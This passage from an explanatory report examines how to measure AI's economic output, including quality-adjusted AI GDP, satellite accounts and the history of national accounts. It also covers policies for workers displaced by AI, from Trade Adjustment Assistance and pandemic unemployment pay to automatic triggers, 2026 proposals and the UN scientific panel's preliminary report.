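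The quality adjustment for training uses algorithmic progress instead of prices. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year, so each unit of computing accomplishes nearly three times as much as it did a year earlier. Combined with a tripling of raw capacity, this makes quality-adjusted training grow about ninefold a year.

To get from there to AI GDP, they add a markup and subtract what the island buys. In 2025 training was worth $110 billion. AI companies sold inference for an estimated $164 billion, assuming revenue of 1.5 times the computing cost. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for staff leaves about $251 billion, roughly the revenue of US passenger airlines. Chip purchases don't change the total, because they are subtracted as imports and added back as investment.

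| Measure | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Raw computing capacity | 212% | 214% |
| Inference, quality-adjusted | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Training, quality-adjusted | 782% | 788% |
| AI production, quality-adjusted | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| AI GDP, quality-adjusted | 2,600% | 2,658% |

Summaries of the paper differ because some quote growth in AI production ("over 2,000%") and others growth in AI GDP ("over 2,500%"). Growth in AI production is the simple average of growth in inference (3,798%) and training (782%), which is 2,290%. AI GDP grows faster partly because the electricity and labour that Korinek and McKelvey subtract grow slowly, and partly because the markup gives inference more weight. Weighting inference at 60% and training at 40% gives about 2,590% for 2024, close to their figure. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to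 Capture AI* (2026) gives spending on computing as $250 billion, but that spending was $219 billion, and $251 billion is AI GDP.

### How a small sector could add five points to growth

AI GDP in 2024 was $102 billion, about 0.35% of the $29.3 trillion US economy. If statisticians had counted all of it as final output, with the quality adjustment, and nothing else in the economy had changed, how much growth would they have reported for 2025?

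AI's contribution to growth in 2025 depends on which year's prices are used. AI output was 27.6 times its 2024 level, so at 2024 prices it would have been worth $2.8 trillion, adding 9.3% to GDP. But AI became so much cheaper that, at 2025 prices, 2024's output would have cost only about $9 billion, and the increase to $251 billion adds about 0.8%. BEA's standard method, the Fisher index, takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors. The square root of 1.093 × 1.008 is about 1.05, so AI would have added about five percentage points to growth in a year when the economy actually grew by about 2%. Korinek and McKelvey give upper bounds of two points for 2024 and four for 2025.

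Nearly all of this comes from the quality adjustment. The table repeats the calculation for 2025 with slower price falls, again counting all AI output as final.

| Yearly fall in AI prices at fixed quality | Growth in AI output | Points added to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | 0.5 |
| 25% | 3.3-fold | 0.7 |
| 50% | 4.9-fold | 1.0 |
| 75% | 9.8-fold | 1.9 |
| 91% (implied by AI GDP) | 27.6-fold | 5.0 |

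Statistical agencies already adjust for quality, which economists call hedonic adjustment. When a computer gets faster at the same price, the agencies record a fall in price. But Korinek and McKelvey note that even a fall of 20–30% a year is unusual in official price indexes. With a fall in that range, AI would have added less than one point.

The formula also affects the other headline figure. Combining inference and training with a Fisher index instead of a plain average lowers estimated growth in AI production in 2024 from 2,290% to about 1,750%.

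### Does a lower price at fixed performance mean more value?

At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, more than the rest of the American economy produced. Nobody would have paid that in 2023 for what AI companies sold two years later. People use so many tokens because tokens are cheap, and many of the extra ones are worth little to them. For example, a clerk who can draft 35 letters for the price of one doesn't have 35 letters to send. Conversable Economist makes the same objection, that hedonic methods adjust for what producers make and don't directly measure how much buyers value the improvement.

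Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain and that people use over-powered models for simple tasks. They also assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same. If companies instead cut their margins to win customers, some of the fall in prices came from those cuts and not from better technology.

The price index is also biased in the other direction. A new top tier of models enters it only a month after appearing, so the index leaves out the value of being able to do something for the first time. An insurer, for example, may gain more from being able to hand over a whole claim to a model than from much cheaper letters. The economist Jerry Hausman found a similar problem in the 1990s, when US statisticians overstated the rise in telephone prices by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they ignored mobile phones.

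### Counting the same gain twice

Most of the $251 billion is already counted in US GDP, either in categories such as software and cloud computing or in the prices of other firms' products. Adding the full amount to GDP would count most of it twice.

Double counting is a bigger problem for the quality adjustment. The design firm in the earlier example pays $25 for an AI tool and sells a program for $100. If $25 buys a tool 16 times as good next year, and the firm sells the same program for the same price, the AI company's output rises from $25 to $400 at last year's prices. The design firm's contribution becomes $100 minus $400, or –$300, because it uses $400 worth of AI. The total is still $100. Adjusting an intermediate input for quality shifts measured contributions to GDP from one industry to another, and GDP grows only if the program gets better or the firm makes more of them.

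The five points would be right only if every improvement in AI passed fully into final products. Better price indexes would raise measured growth for the part of AI output that is final, which includes household subscriptions, exports and the training that counts as investment. Nobody yet has good figures for how large that part is after adjusting for quality.

When the internet spread, economists looked for a similar error in GDP and concluded that it was real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that GDP is badly wrong today, but they think AI may turn out differently. People's time limited the gains from earlier technologies, which helped people work, and that limit disappears if AI replaces labour. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with a worker's wages instead of with last year's model. AI prices might stop collapsing, and growth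 in AI capacity could turn into growth in GDP quite suddenly.

This is plausible, but by then ordinary GDP would also show the change, because it would count the settled claims and finished programs. AI GDP would be most valuable as an early warning, and its record on that is poor so far. It grew about 27-fold in both 2024 and 2025, yet *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, found only small effects on productivity and the labour market. A benefit triggered automatically by quality-adjusted AI output would have started paying out two years ago.

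The unadjusted figures may be more useful to a finance ministry. A 10% tax on AI computing would have raised about $22 billion in 2025 if companies had not responded to it, and the ministry could not have estimated this from official statistics. Korinek and McKelvey also worry about ten-year revenue forecasts, which depend on how quickly AI erodes the wages that governments tax.

Korinek works at the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which gains if people believe AI output is growing 27-fold a year. The paper discloses this, and he wrote it as a professor and a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. Its main data come from outside researchers, and its method is public, so others can rerun the numbers with different assumptions, as in the table above. Some of its conclusions would not suit Anthropic, since better measurement would make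 AI companies easier to tax. The more serious weakness is that the paper relies on guesses about profit margins and about how computing divides between training and inference, although Anthropic knows both for its own business.

### Satellite accounts

Satellite accounts are a standard way to measure an activity that cuts across industries. They are attached to the national accounts and describe one activity in more detail, using the same definitions. BEA has made them for outdoor recreation, tourism, the marine economy (1.8% of US GDP in 2022) and the digital economy (10%). An AI satellite account would give policymakers a total they could compare directly with GDP, unlike quality-adjusted AI GDP.

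*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains how BEA builds a satellite account. BEA chooses the relevant products from detailed tables of what each industry makes and buys. It then estimates how much of each product belongs to the activity being measured, and uses the tables to work out the output, jobs and pay. For example, if software publishers sold $400 billion of software and other evidence suggested that 15% of it was AI, $60 billion would go into the AI account. Satellite accounts can overlap, so the same $60 billion could also appear in the digital economy account.

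Estimation is the hard part for AI. The tables have no separate line for it, although they are detailed enough to list three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. Highfill and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with company accounts, data from private research firms, or counts of occupations such as data scientists, and warn that new government surveys would take many years. BEA would also have to decide what to include, and data centre buildings are one of the arguable cases.

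BEA is preparing experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy, covering activities such as data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. Its director, Arora (2026), promised in June to publish them before the end of the year, and in late November BEA still listed them as planned for 2026. The statistics will refer to the "SI economy", because an executive order in September told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A first estimate doesn't guarantee a lasting series. For example, the latest edition of the digital economy account listed on BEA's *Digital Economy* page dates from December 2023.

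Britain is at an earlier stage. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, from September 2026, sets out a plan for an AI account and lists the product categories it might include. One difficulty is deciding where production happens. If a British insurer uses an American model running on servers in Ireland, statisticians have to work out which country produced the service and who owns the model. The ONS also cannot yet separate investment in data centres from other investment.

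The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the United Nations standard that most countries follow, makes AI a subcategory of computer software. According to Strassner's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, countries would use the market price to value AI that a company buys, and the cost of production to value AI that it builds for itself. A model that a company built for itself for $1 billion would therefore enter the accounts at $1 billion whether it was a breakthrough or a failure. Coyle and Poquiz, economists at Cambridge, welcome more detail but think statisticians also need to measure which tasks AI does and how well, which would bring the national accounts closer to the labour surveys.

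Brookings proposes a quicker stopgap, an index of the tokens that AI companies process for each industry and region. It would probably be easier to produce than a satellite account, since companies already meter tokens for billing. But it would count all tokens equally, regardless of what they were used for.

### How the national accounts began

The national accounts that statisticians are now trying to adapt came out of the Great Depression. When the American economy collapsed after 1929, nobody knew by how much. According to Popa, in *Am învățat să numărăm tancurile și am crezut că măsurăm prosperitatea* ("We learned to count tanks and thought we were measuring prosperity"), people judged how the economy was doing by how many railway freight cars companies were loading.

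In June 1932 the Senate asked the Commerce Department for estimates of national income. The department borrowed Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body whose staff had been estimating national income since the 1920s. As Rockoff describes, Kuznets led the team that produced the first federal estimates and set up the unit that would update them. His team compiled the figures from industrial censuses and scattered government reports, and sometimes questioned farmers and factory owners directly. Their report, published in January 1934, showed that national income had fallen by almost half in three years. Kuznets called the figures an amalgam of approximate estimates and warned that a nation's welfare could scarcely be inferred from its national income.

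Kuznets had not wanted to count military spending, but officials planning for World War II needed to know how much the country could produce, including tanks. By 1942 the Commerce Department was publishing gross national product, the forerunner of GDP. The department published a full set of accounts in 1947, 15 years after the Senate's request. The first international standard followed in 1953.

Korinek and McKelvey take their precedent from research and development (R&D) rather than from Kuznets. The proposal to count R&D as investment in the national accounts took decades to be adopted. Nithin Kamath, founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha, comes closest to using Kuznets as a precedent. In a post reported in Business Today's *Cook dinner instead of ordering in, GDP falls*, he retold the history of GDP to argue that a measure built for an industrial economy fits an AI economy badly. That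 history is more encouraging about speed than the history of R&D. The Senate had a rough estimate that a president could use about a year and a half after requesting it, and officials spent the next 13 years turning it into a system.

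## Income support and retraining for displaced workers

Better statistics help displaced workers only if an agency can get money or training to them in time. The United States has tried to do this on a large scale at least twice. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered longer benefits and free training to people who lost their jobs to imports, but it reached few of the workers Congress intended to help. In 2020, during the pandemic, Congress added hundreds of billions of dollars to unemployment pay. This reached tens of millions of people but lost a great deal of money to fraud.

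### Trade Adjustment Assistance

President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and promised that workers would not bear the full cost. Under the 1962 trade law, people who lost their jobs mainly because a trade agreement had increased imports could get up to 75% of their old wage for a year, counting unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks of payments if they were in training. Officials rejected all 26 applications that workers filed in about the first six years, as Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. Congress had narrowed the law's wording during negotiations, and the tariff commission that judged the claims interpreted it even more narrowly.

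In 1974 Congress loosened the test and required a decision within 60 days. Officials approved about 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. But approval still depended heavily on who was judging. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982.

In the programme's later form, a group of laid-off workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department. An investigator decided whether imports or a move of production abroad had contributed to the layoffs. If so, each worker could apply to a state agency for up to three years of training and for extended unemployment benefits while they trained, according to Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021).

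The rise of Chinese imports was the programme's biggest test. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that it eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Yet from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered an average of only about 130,000 workers a year, including those affected by imports from other countries, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Autor and his colleagues found that workers hit by Chinese competition turned to disability benefits instead.

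Congress did not extend the programme past the expiry date set in a 2015 law, so the U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to approve new workers since 1 July 2022. People kept applying, and by December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*, a fact sheet on the United Steelworkers' website. The Department still accepts petitions by fax and email but can't decide them unless Congress revives the programme.

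Investigators would have a harder job in an AI version of the program. Imports appear in customs records, and an investigator can ask a factory's customers whether they have switched to foreign suppliers. Software leaves no such records, and even the employer may not know whether AI was the cause. A strict test of AI's role would probably exclude almost everyone, as the trade program's test did in the 1960s. A loose test would help nearly everyone who loses a job. Leibenluft recommends something close to this, with much better support for all displaced workers and something extra for those whom AI harms in unusual ways. Without broad support, a well-paid analyst displaced by AI could get far more help than a cashier whose shop closed for some other reason.

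### Did the training help those who got it?

Evaluating the programme is difficult because people choose whether to train. Those who sign up may have the worst prospects or be the most determined, so comparing them with other unemployed people can understate or overstate the programme's effect. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by using differences between Labor Department investigators. Within the same industry, some investigators approved many more petitions than others, and workers couldn't choose their investigator.

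Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of petitions and a strict one approves 60%, and each handles petitions covering 1,000 similar workers. Over the next decade, the lenient investigator's workers earn an average of $10,000 more than the strict one's, or $10 million in total. The only difference between the groups is that 200 more of the lenient investigator's workers were approved, so approval raised those workers' earnings by an average of $50,000.

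Hyman applied a version of this method to about 300,000 workers. Workers who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from spending more time in work. In counties with high unemployment, those who took up the benefits were about 50 percentage points more likely to change industry and 30 points more likely to move to another local labour market.

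The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman suspects that the skills went out of date, because the gains faded only in states where training was short. For a worker who took both training and benefits, the government spent about $20,000 on two years of training and about $30,000 on benefits during it, roughly as much as the worker gained. Hyman puts the annual return between zero and 9.1%, and regards that as a lower bound because some approved workers never enrolled.

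The Labor Department's own earlier evaluation was much less favorable. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. It compared participants with similar people on ordinary unemployment insurance over four years. By the end, participants had almost caught up with the comparison group and were slightly ahead on some measures. A four-year study counts nearly all the cost of a long course but only part of the benefit, and many of these workers finished training during the Great Recession. Hyman's method is more convincing, but his result applies to borderline cases, the ones on which investigators would disagree.

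If AI makes new skills obsolete faster than trade did, retraining will be worth less relative to its cost. For example, if the gains faded twice as fast and their total value halved, the worker would gain $30,000 instead of $60,000. Subtracting the $10,000 of lost income would leave $20,000, compared with a public cost of $50,000.

Another part of the programme, wage insurance, got better results for less money. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over who took a worse-paid job could claim half the difference in annual wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Leibenluft describes a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8–17% in the first two years and raised earnings by $18,000 over four years. The government got back more than it spent, through higher tax payments and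 shorter benefit claims. Trials of wage insurance in Canada and Germany had less encouraging results.

### When retraining works

Displaced workers need help. In Sweden, people who lost their jobs earned 24% less than similar workers a year later and still 8% less after ten years, according to *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023), and some never worked again.

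Results for retraining vary with the kind of training. A study of displaced workers in the 1990s estimated that going back to college raised long-run earnings by 6–8%. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) found larger gains among Ohio workers who enrolled before the Great Recession, some of whom were followed for ten years. Short courses that teach skills for a particular industry, in partnership with its employers, have done best in randomised trials, raising earnings by roughly 12–34%. But these courses screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, and the trials involved only a few thousand people.

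Cheaper help with job-hunting has had less consistent results. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) lists earlier trials in which the state called in benefit claimants for interviews, job-search help or training. One raised earnings in Washington, DC, but not in Florida. Another, in Nevada in 2009, shortened claims and raised both employment and earnings. Several others found no effect.

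Some companies retrain workers while they are still employed. In a column in Mint, Glenn Hubbard, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and Luke Pardue of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group praise AT&T for working out which jobs it would need to fill and preparing its existing staff for them. This avoids the months out of work that make retraining expensive. Unlike AT&T, though, an insurer that automates most of its claims work may not have other jobs to offer its staff.

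The best programmes could also stop working if they grew too much. If a city's hospitals need 500 technicians, the first 500 trainees will do well whoever teaches them, but the next 5,000 would find no openings and might push down the pay of the first 500. Governments have little evidence about how well retraining works when many occupations shrink at once. GovAI doubts that the pilots, grants and tax credits in recent congressional bills could expand fast enough if AI's effects arrived quickly.

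Training doesn't help if skills aren't the problem. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports that Rachel Lipson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, distinguishes four reasons why employers might hire fewer beginners. Young people may lack the right skills or fail to find suitable employers, there may be too few jobs, or beginners may cost more than they produce. If the last reason is the cause, a government would do better to subsidise beginners' wages than to train them further.

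### Pandemic unemployment pay

In spring 2020 more than six million Americans filed for unemployment insurance in a single week. The previous record, from 1982, was 695,000. Each state runs its own program with its own rules and computers, and some of the software dated from the 1970s and 1980s.

Congress passed the emergency law on 27 March. Partly because of that software, the law added a flat $600 a week to state benefits. This was roughly the difference between the average weekly wage and the average weekly benefit, but few workers earned the average wage. A cashier who had earned $400 a week might get $200 from the state and $600 from the federal government, or twice her old pay. A manager who had earned $2,000 a week in Florida, where the state benefit was capped at $275, would get $875. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of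 eligible workers could receive more than they had earned, and that the median worker's benefit was 145% of lost wages.

The flat payment at least started quickly, on average about 25 days after the law passed, according to the Labor Department's inspector general. States took about 50 days to start paying the extra weeks of benefits that the same law gave to people who had used theirs up. That change was simpler on paper, but it required states to reopen old claims. States normally make about nine in ten first payments within three weeks, but in mid-2020 they made little more than half in that time.

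Speed also made fraud easier. Congress created a separate benefit for the self-employed, who had never paid into the system, and for most of 2020 applicants could certify their own eligibility without documents. Criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits in several states at once. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated that fraud took $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. Even the lower figure is about 185 times the $540 million that Congress gave Trade Adjustment Assistance for 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

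Trade Adjustment Assistance required checks on every claim and failed to reach most of the people it was meant to help. Pandemic unemployment benefits, which involved very little checking, kept millions of families out of poverty. The choice between careful checks and broad coverage would be much less stark if states could match a claim against wage records, identity records and other states' claims within a day, but American states' wage records are quarterly, which is too slow for that.

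### Short-time work in Germany

Germany paid most of its workers through their employers instead. Under its short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, a firm with too little work cuts its workers' hours rather than dismissing them. The firm pays for the hours worked, and the Federal Employment Agency pays 60% of the lost take-home wage, or 67% for parents. A clerk who normally takes home €2,000 a month and drops to half-time would get €1,000 for her work and €600 from the scheme. In 2020 the government raised the rate to as much as 80%, or 87% for parents, after six months on the scheme.

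In April 2020, about 6 million people in Germany, nearly a fifth of employees, were on short-time work. Registered unemployment rose only from about 5% to a little over 6%, while American unemployment went from 3.5% to 14.8%. The German and American increases aren't quite comparable, because many of the unemployed Americans expected to return to their old jobs and did. Paying the support was simpler in Germany because employers already knew each worker's pay and bank details. They paid the allowance with the wages and claimed it back from the federal employment agency, which could audit their records afterwards. The scheme cost about €22 billion in 2020, and the agency spent most of the roughly €26 billion reserve it had built up in better years.

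Ordinary short-time work is meant for temporary shortages of work. If AI has permanently taken over half of a firm's claims handling, the scheme would pay the clerks to wait for work that isn't coming back and keep them from looking elsewhere. Germany has a separate version for permanent job losses, in which workers move into a "transfer company" for up to 12 months and receive the same allowance along with advice and training. Since 2024 the federal employment agency has also been able to pay wages during retraining at firms going through structural change, if a collective or company agreement covers it.

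A country without such a scheme would struggle to build one during a crisis, because the scheme needs employers who know the rules and an agency that can check their claims. About half of American states offer something similar, but few employers use it.

### Automatic triggers

The United States already has a trigger for extending unemployment benefits. Under a 1970 law, a state pays extra weeks when the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States may also adopt other triggers, including one based on the total unemployment rate.

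The 5% threshold is hard to reach in states that make claiming difficult, because the rate counts only people who successfully claim. Under the 20% condition, if a state's rate jumps to 6% and stays there for three years, the extra weeks stop in the third year, because 6% is no longer higher than before. This is one reason Congress has had to pass emergency extensions in recessions. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) calls for the extension to be automatic and the same in every state.

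Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a simpler rule in 2019. The government would send payments to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. In a labour force of about 170 million, half a point is about 850,000 more unemployed people.

Suppose AI puts a million insurance office and call centre workers out of work at an even pace over six months, and none of them finds another job quickly. The unemployment rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points a month. Its three-month average would be just under the threshold in the sixth month and cross it in the seventh. Most states pay regular benefits for 26 weeks, so the rule would extend benefits at about the time the first of these workers used up theirs.

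If firms instead stopped hiring beginners, the rule would never trigger. Applied to the whole country, the 12% shortfall among 22–25-year-olds in the ADP payroll data would be about 1.4 million jobs, which is probably an overestimate. The shortfall built up over more than three and a half years, or about 400,000 people a year. If all of them were looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.24 points a year, less than half of what the rule requires. The total rise would be more than 0.8 points, but the rule only looks back 12 months. In reality, many of these young people would take worse jobs or stay in education, so the rate would hardly move.

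Even if the rule were triggered, most of them would get nothing. Unemployment insurance requires a record of recent wages, and a graduate who has never had a job doesn't have one.

A government could choose an indicator that catches the loss of entry-level jobs, but every indicator can also go off for the wrong reason.

| Indicator | Published | Shows missing beginners? | A likely cause of false alarms |
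|---|---|---|---|
| Share of insured workers claiming benefits | Weekly | No | A rule change that makes claiming easier |
| Unemployment rate | Monthly | Barely | More people starting to look for work |
| Employment rate at ages 22–25 | Monthly | Yes | More young people staying in education |
| Young workers' jobs in AI-exposed occupations | Monthly, from private payroll data | Yes | High interest rates, or a change in the payroll firm's clients |

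The Sahm rule signaled a recession in July 2024, but none followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, many of them recent immigrants, were looking for work. Raising the rule's threshold would reduce false alarms but leave more people waiting for support.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the trigger releases. Extra weeks of unemployment benefit cost little in that case, because people who can find jobs don't need them. Cheques to every household cost the same whether or not there is a recession. So a government can use a sensitive trigger for extra weeks of benefit or apprenticeship subsidies, but should require much stronger evidence before it sends money to everyone.

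### Proposals in 2026

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the available policies into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation; one example is an Illinois law that bars AI from replacing community college teachers. "Steers" influence employers' and workers' choices, for example by taxing companies that replace staff with AI. "Buffers" include unemployment insurance and retraining, and "shifts" are deeper changes such as a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth. This is a good checklist for legislators who have considered only training, but it doesn't cover how much to spend on each group or when. Brookings relies on grants and gifts, and its donors have included Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

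The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, ran a task force with the chipmaker NVIDIA. SCSP's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* (December 2026), makes 19 recommendations, ideally to be carried out within 12 to 24 months. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), it proposes changes to unemployment insurance, paid residencies for beginners, learning accounts that people keep when they change jobs, relocation support and AI-specific adjustment assistance. The task force also wants governments to set labour-market thresholds in advance and expand support when the economy crosses them. An "AI Prosperity Fund" would pay for some of this, but the report gives no amount and doesn't settle where the money would come from.

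SCSP's *AI & the Future of Work* lists the task force's chairs as Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, NVIDIA co-founder Chris Malachowsky and SCSP head Ylli Bajraktari, and its members included an OpenAI executive. NVIDIA sells AI chips, so it has reasons to prefer training and learning accounts to a tax on computing. The proposal for AI-specific assistance is the weakest part, unless the task force can find a test of AI's role in a layoff that an investigator could apply in days.

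Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo sat on that task force and co-chairs the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce with Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. Two think tanks, the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the left-leaning Urban Institute, host the commission. It has about a year to write policy "playbooks" for several possible AI futures, in time to influence the next presidential campaign. It is asking foundations, companies and individuals for money and names no donors on its homepage. A new nonprofit, RAISE US, already has more than $500 million for work on the AI transition, according to Fain. That is almost as much as Congress gave Trade Adjustment Assistance in the program's last year of normal operation.

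Anthropic's framework, which the company published in June, is the one most directly tied to scenarios. It uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger:

| Scenario | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | About 5% | Savings accounts with shares in growth, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping staff |
| Recession-level | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit industries, basic payments to people without benefits |
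| Transformative | Above past peaks | Long-term income support, possibly new taxes on AI or a universal basic income |

At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulation to slow displacement, provided it applied to every firm. The plan has a gap between the first two rows. The basic payments would cover beginners who can't find work, which unemployment insurance doesn't, but they don't start until the second row. A slow loss of entry-level jobs might never raise unemployment that far. Going from 5% to 10% means about 8.5 million more unemployed people, and the United States has reached 10% only three times since World War II. Anthropic does say that governments should also watch other signals, including labour force participation and wages. Moving the payments for beginners into the first row, with their own trigger, would fix most of the problem.

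Anthropic funded its own plan and would gain from some versions of the future it describes. In the most extreme scenario of a later company report, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, according to Truthdig's opinion article *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* The article argues that Anthropic can't become profitable without displacing a huge number of workers. In the plan, Anthropic does promise to pay a "fair share" of new taxes, but it has not endorsed a specific tax.

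Hubbard and Pardue want the next Congress to bring back wage insurance in an expanded form, and Anthropic puts it in the first row of its plan. Claimants only have to show two payslips, so no investigator has to decide why a job disappeared. But workers must find a new job before they can collect it, so it would do little in a transition where jobs are scarce.

Almost all these plans would run through the same state unemployment systems that struggled in 2020. Replacing the software takes years, so a government has to start before it knows which scenario it is in. In 2021 Congress set aside $2 billion to modernise the systems and prevent fraud, and in 2023 it took half back.

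## The UN scientific panel on AI and the IPCC comparison

In 2025 the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give governments the same summary of the evidence on AI, including its effects on jobs. Most governments have no AI Economics Institute, and no payroll company publishes monthly figures on their young workers. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and publish a report every year. People often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports inform climate negotiations.

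### How the Panel came about

The idea came from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments agreed to it in principle in September 2024, and on 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. In it, governments asked the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members could write that retraining has had mixed results, for example, but not that governments should spend less on it. They can also publish short briefs on single themes, but they must leave out military uses of AI.

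The resolution gives the Panel no power to demand data from a company, commission a survey or inspect a model. The Assembly also did not give the Panel a budget. UN staff support it using existing resources and contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

Guterres chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed the applicants, according to China Daily's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

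The General Assembly appointed all 40 members in February 2026. The United States had let the founding resolution pass six months earlier, but this time it insisted on a recorded vote, and its representative called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. More than 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

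### Jobs and productivity in the preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and released a 58-page preliminary report on 1 July. The report's section on economics is less than two pages long. The Panel lists its members' fields as technical and applied AI, safety, infrastructure, policy and ethics, but not economics.

The Panel finds good evidence that AI makes people more productive at well-defined tasks such as writing and coding, but it cannot yet say whether these gains will lead to faster growth across whole economies. Firms first have to spend money on data, training and reorganisation. Measured productivity can stay flat or even dip while they do so, which means weak results now don't rule out large gains later.

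The forecasts the Panel collected vary widely. At the low end, AI raises total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 1% over ten years. Middle estimates put the gain in GDP at 5–7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks.

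The Panel also cites a large survey of forecasters, but its report describes the result inconsistently. In the main text, the median forecast is that AI will contribute about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030. A footnote describes the same 1.2% as total factor productivity growth, with no mention of AI's share. US total factor productivity has typically grown by 0.5–1% a year since the mid-2000s. If the footnote is right, the forecasters expect AI to add a few tenths of a percentage point, and a finance minister who relied on the main text would expect several times as much.

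The Panel contrasts a fall of about 15% in young Americans' relative employment in AI-exposed occupations with Danish data showing almost no effect. It treats the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but these two studies can't show it, because Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study covered only people who already had jobs, whereas the American gap comes from beginners not being hired.

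The Panel warns of "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI, which it thinks is particularly common when companies explain layoffs. Overall, it concludes that current research doesn't show how AI will affect the labour market. New kinds of work have replaced old ones before, but the new jobs may not be good or widely available, and people starting their careers could lose out.

### What poorer countries can see and do

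Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and from large firms and formal jobs. The Panel points out that two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere, where policies based on such studies may not fit. In Latin America, for instance, the jobs most exposed to generative AI belong mainly to educated city dwellers with formal contracts. Street traders do not appear in payroll databases, so even the best methods for studying American or Danish workers would miss them.

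The Panel argues that poorer countries lack both access to AI and the capacity to shape it. It cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A country that rents foreign models can use AI without being able to inspect it, adapt it to local languages or prevent the supplier from withdrawing it. Many rich countries' governments also lack the technical staff to assess the most advanced models.

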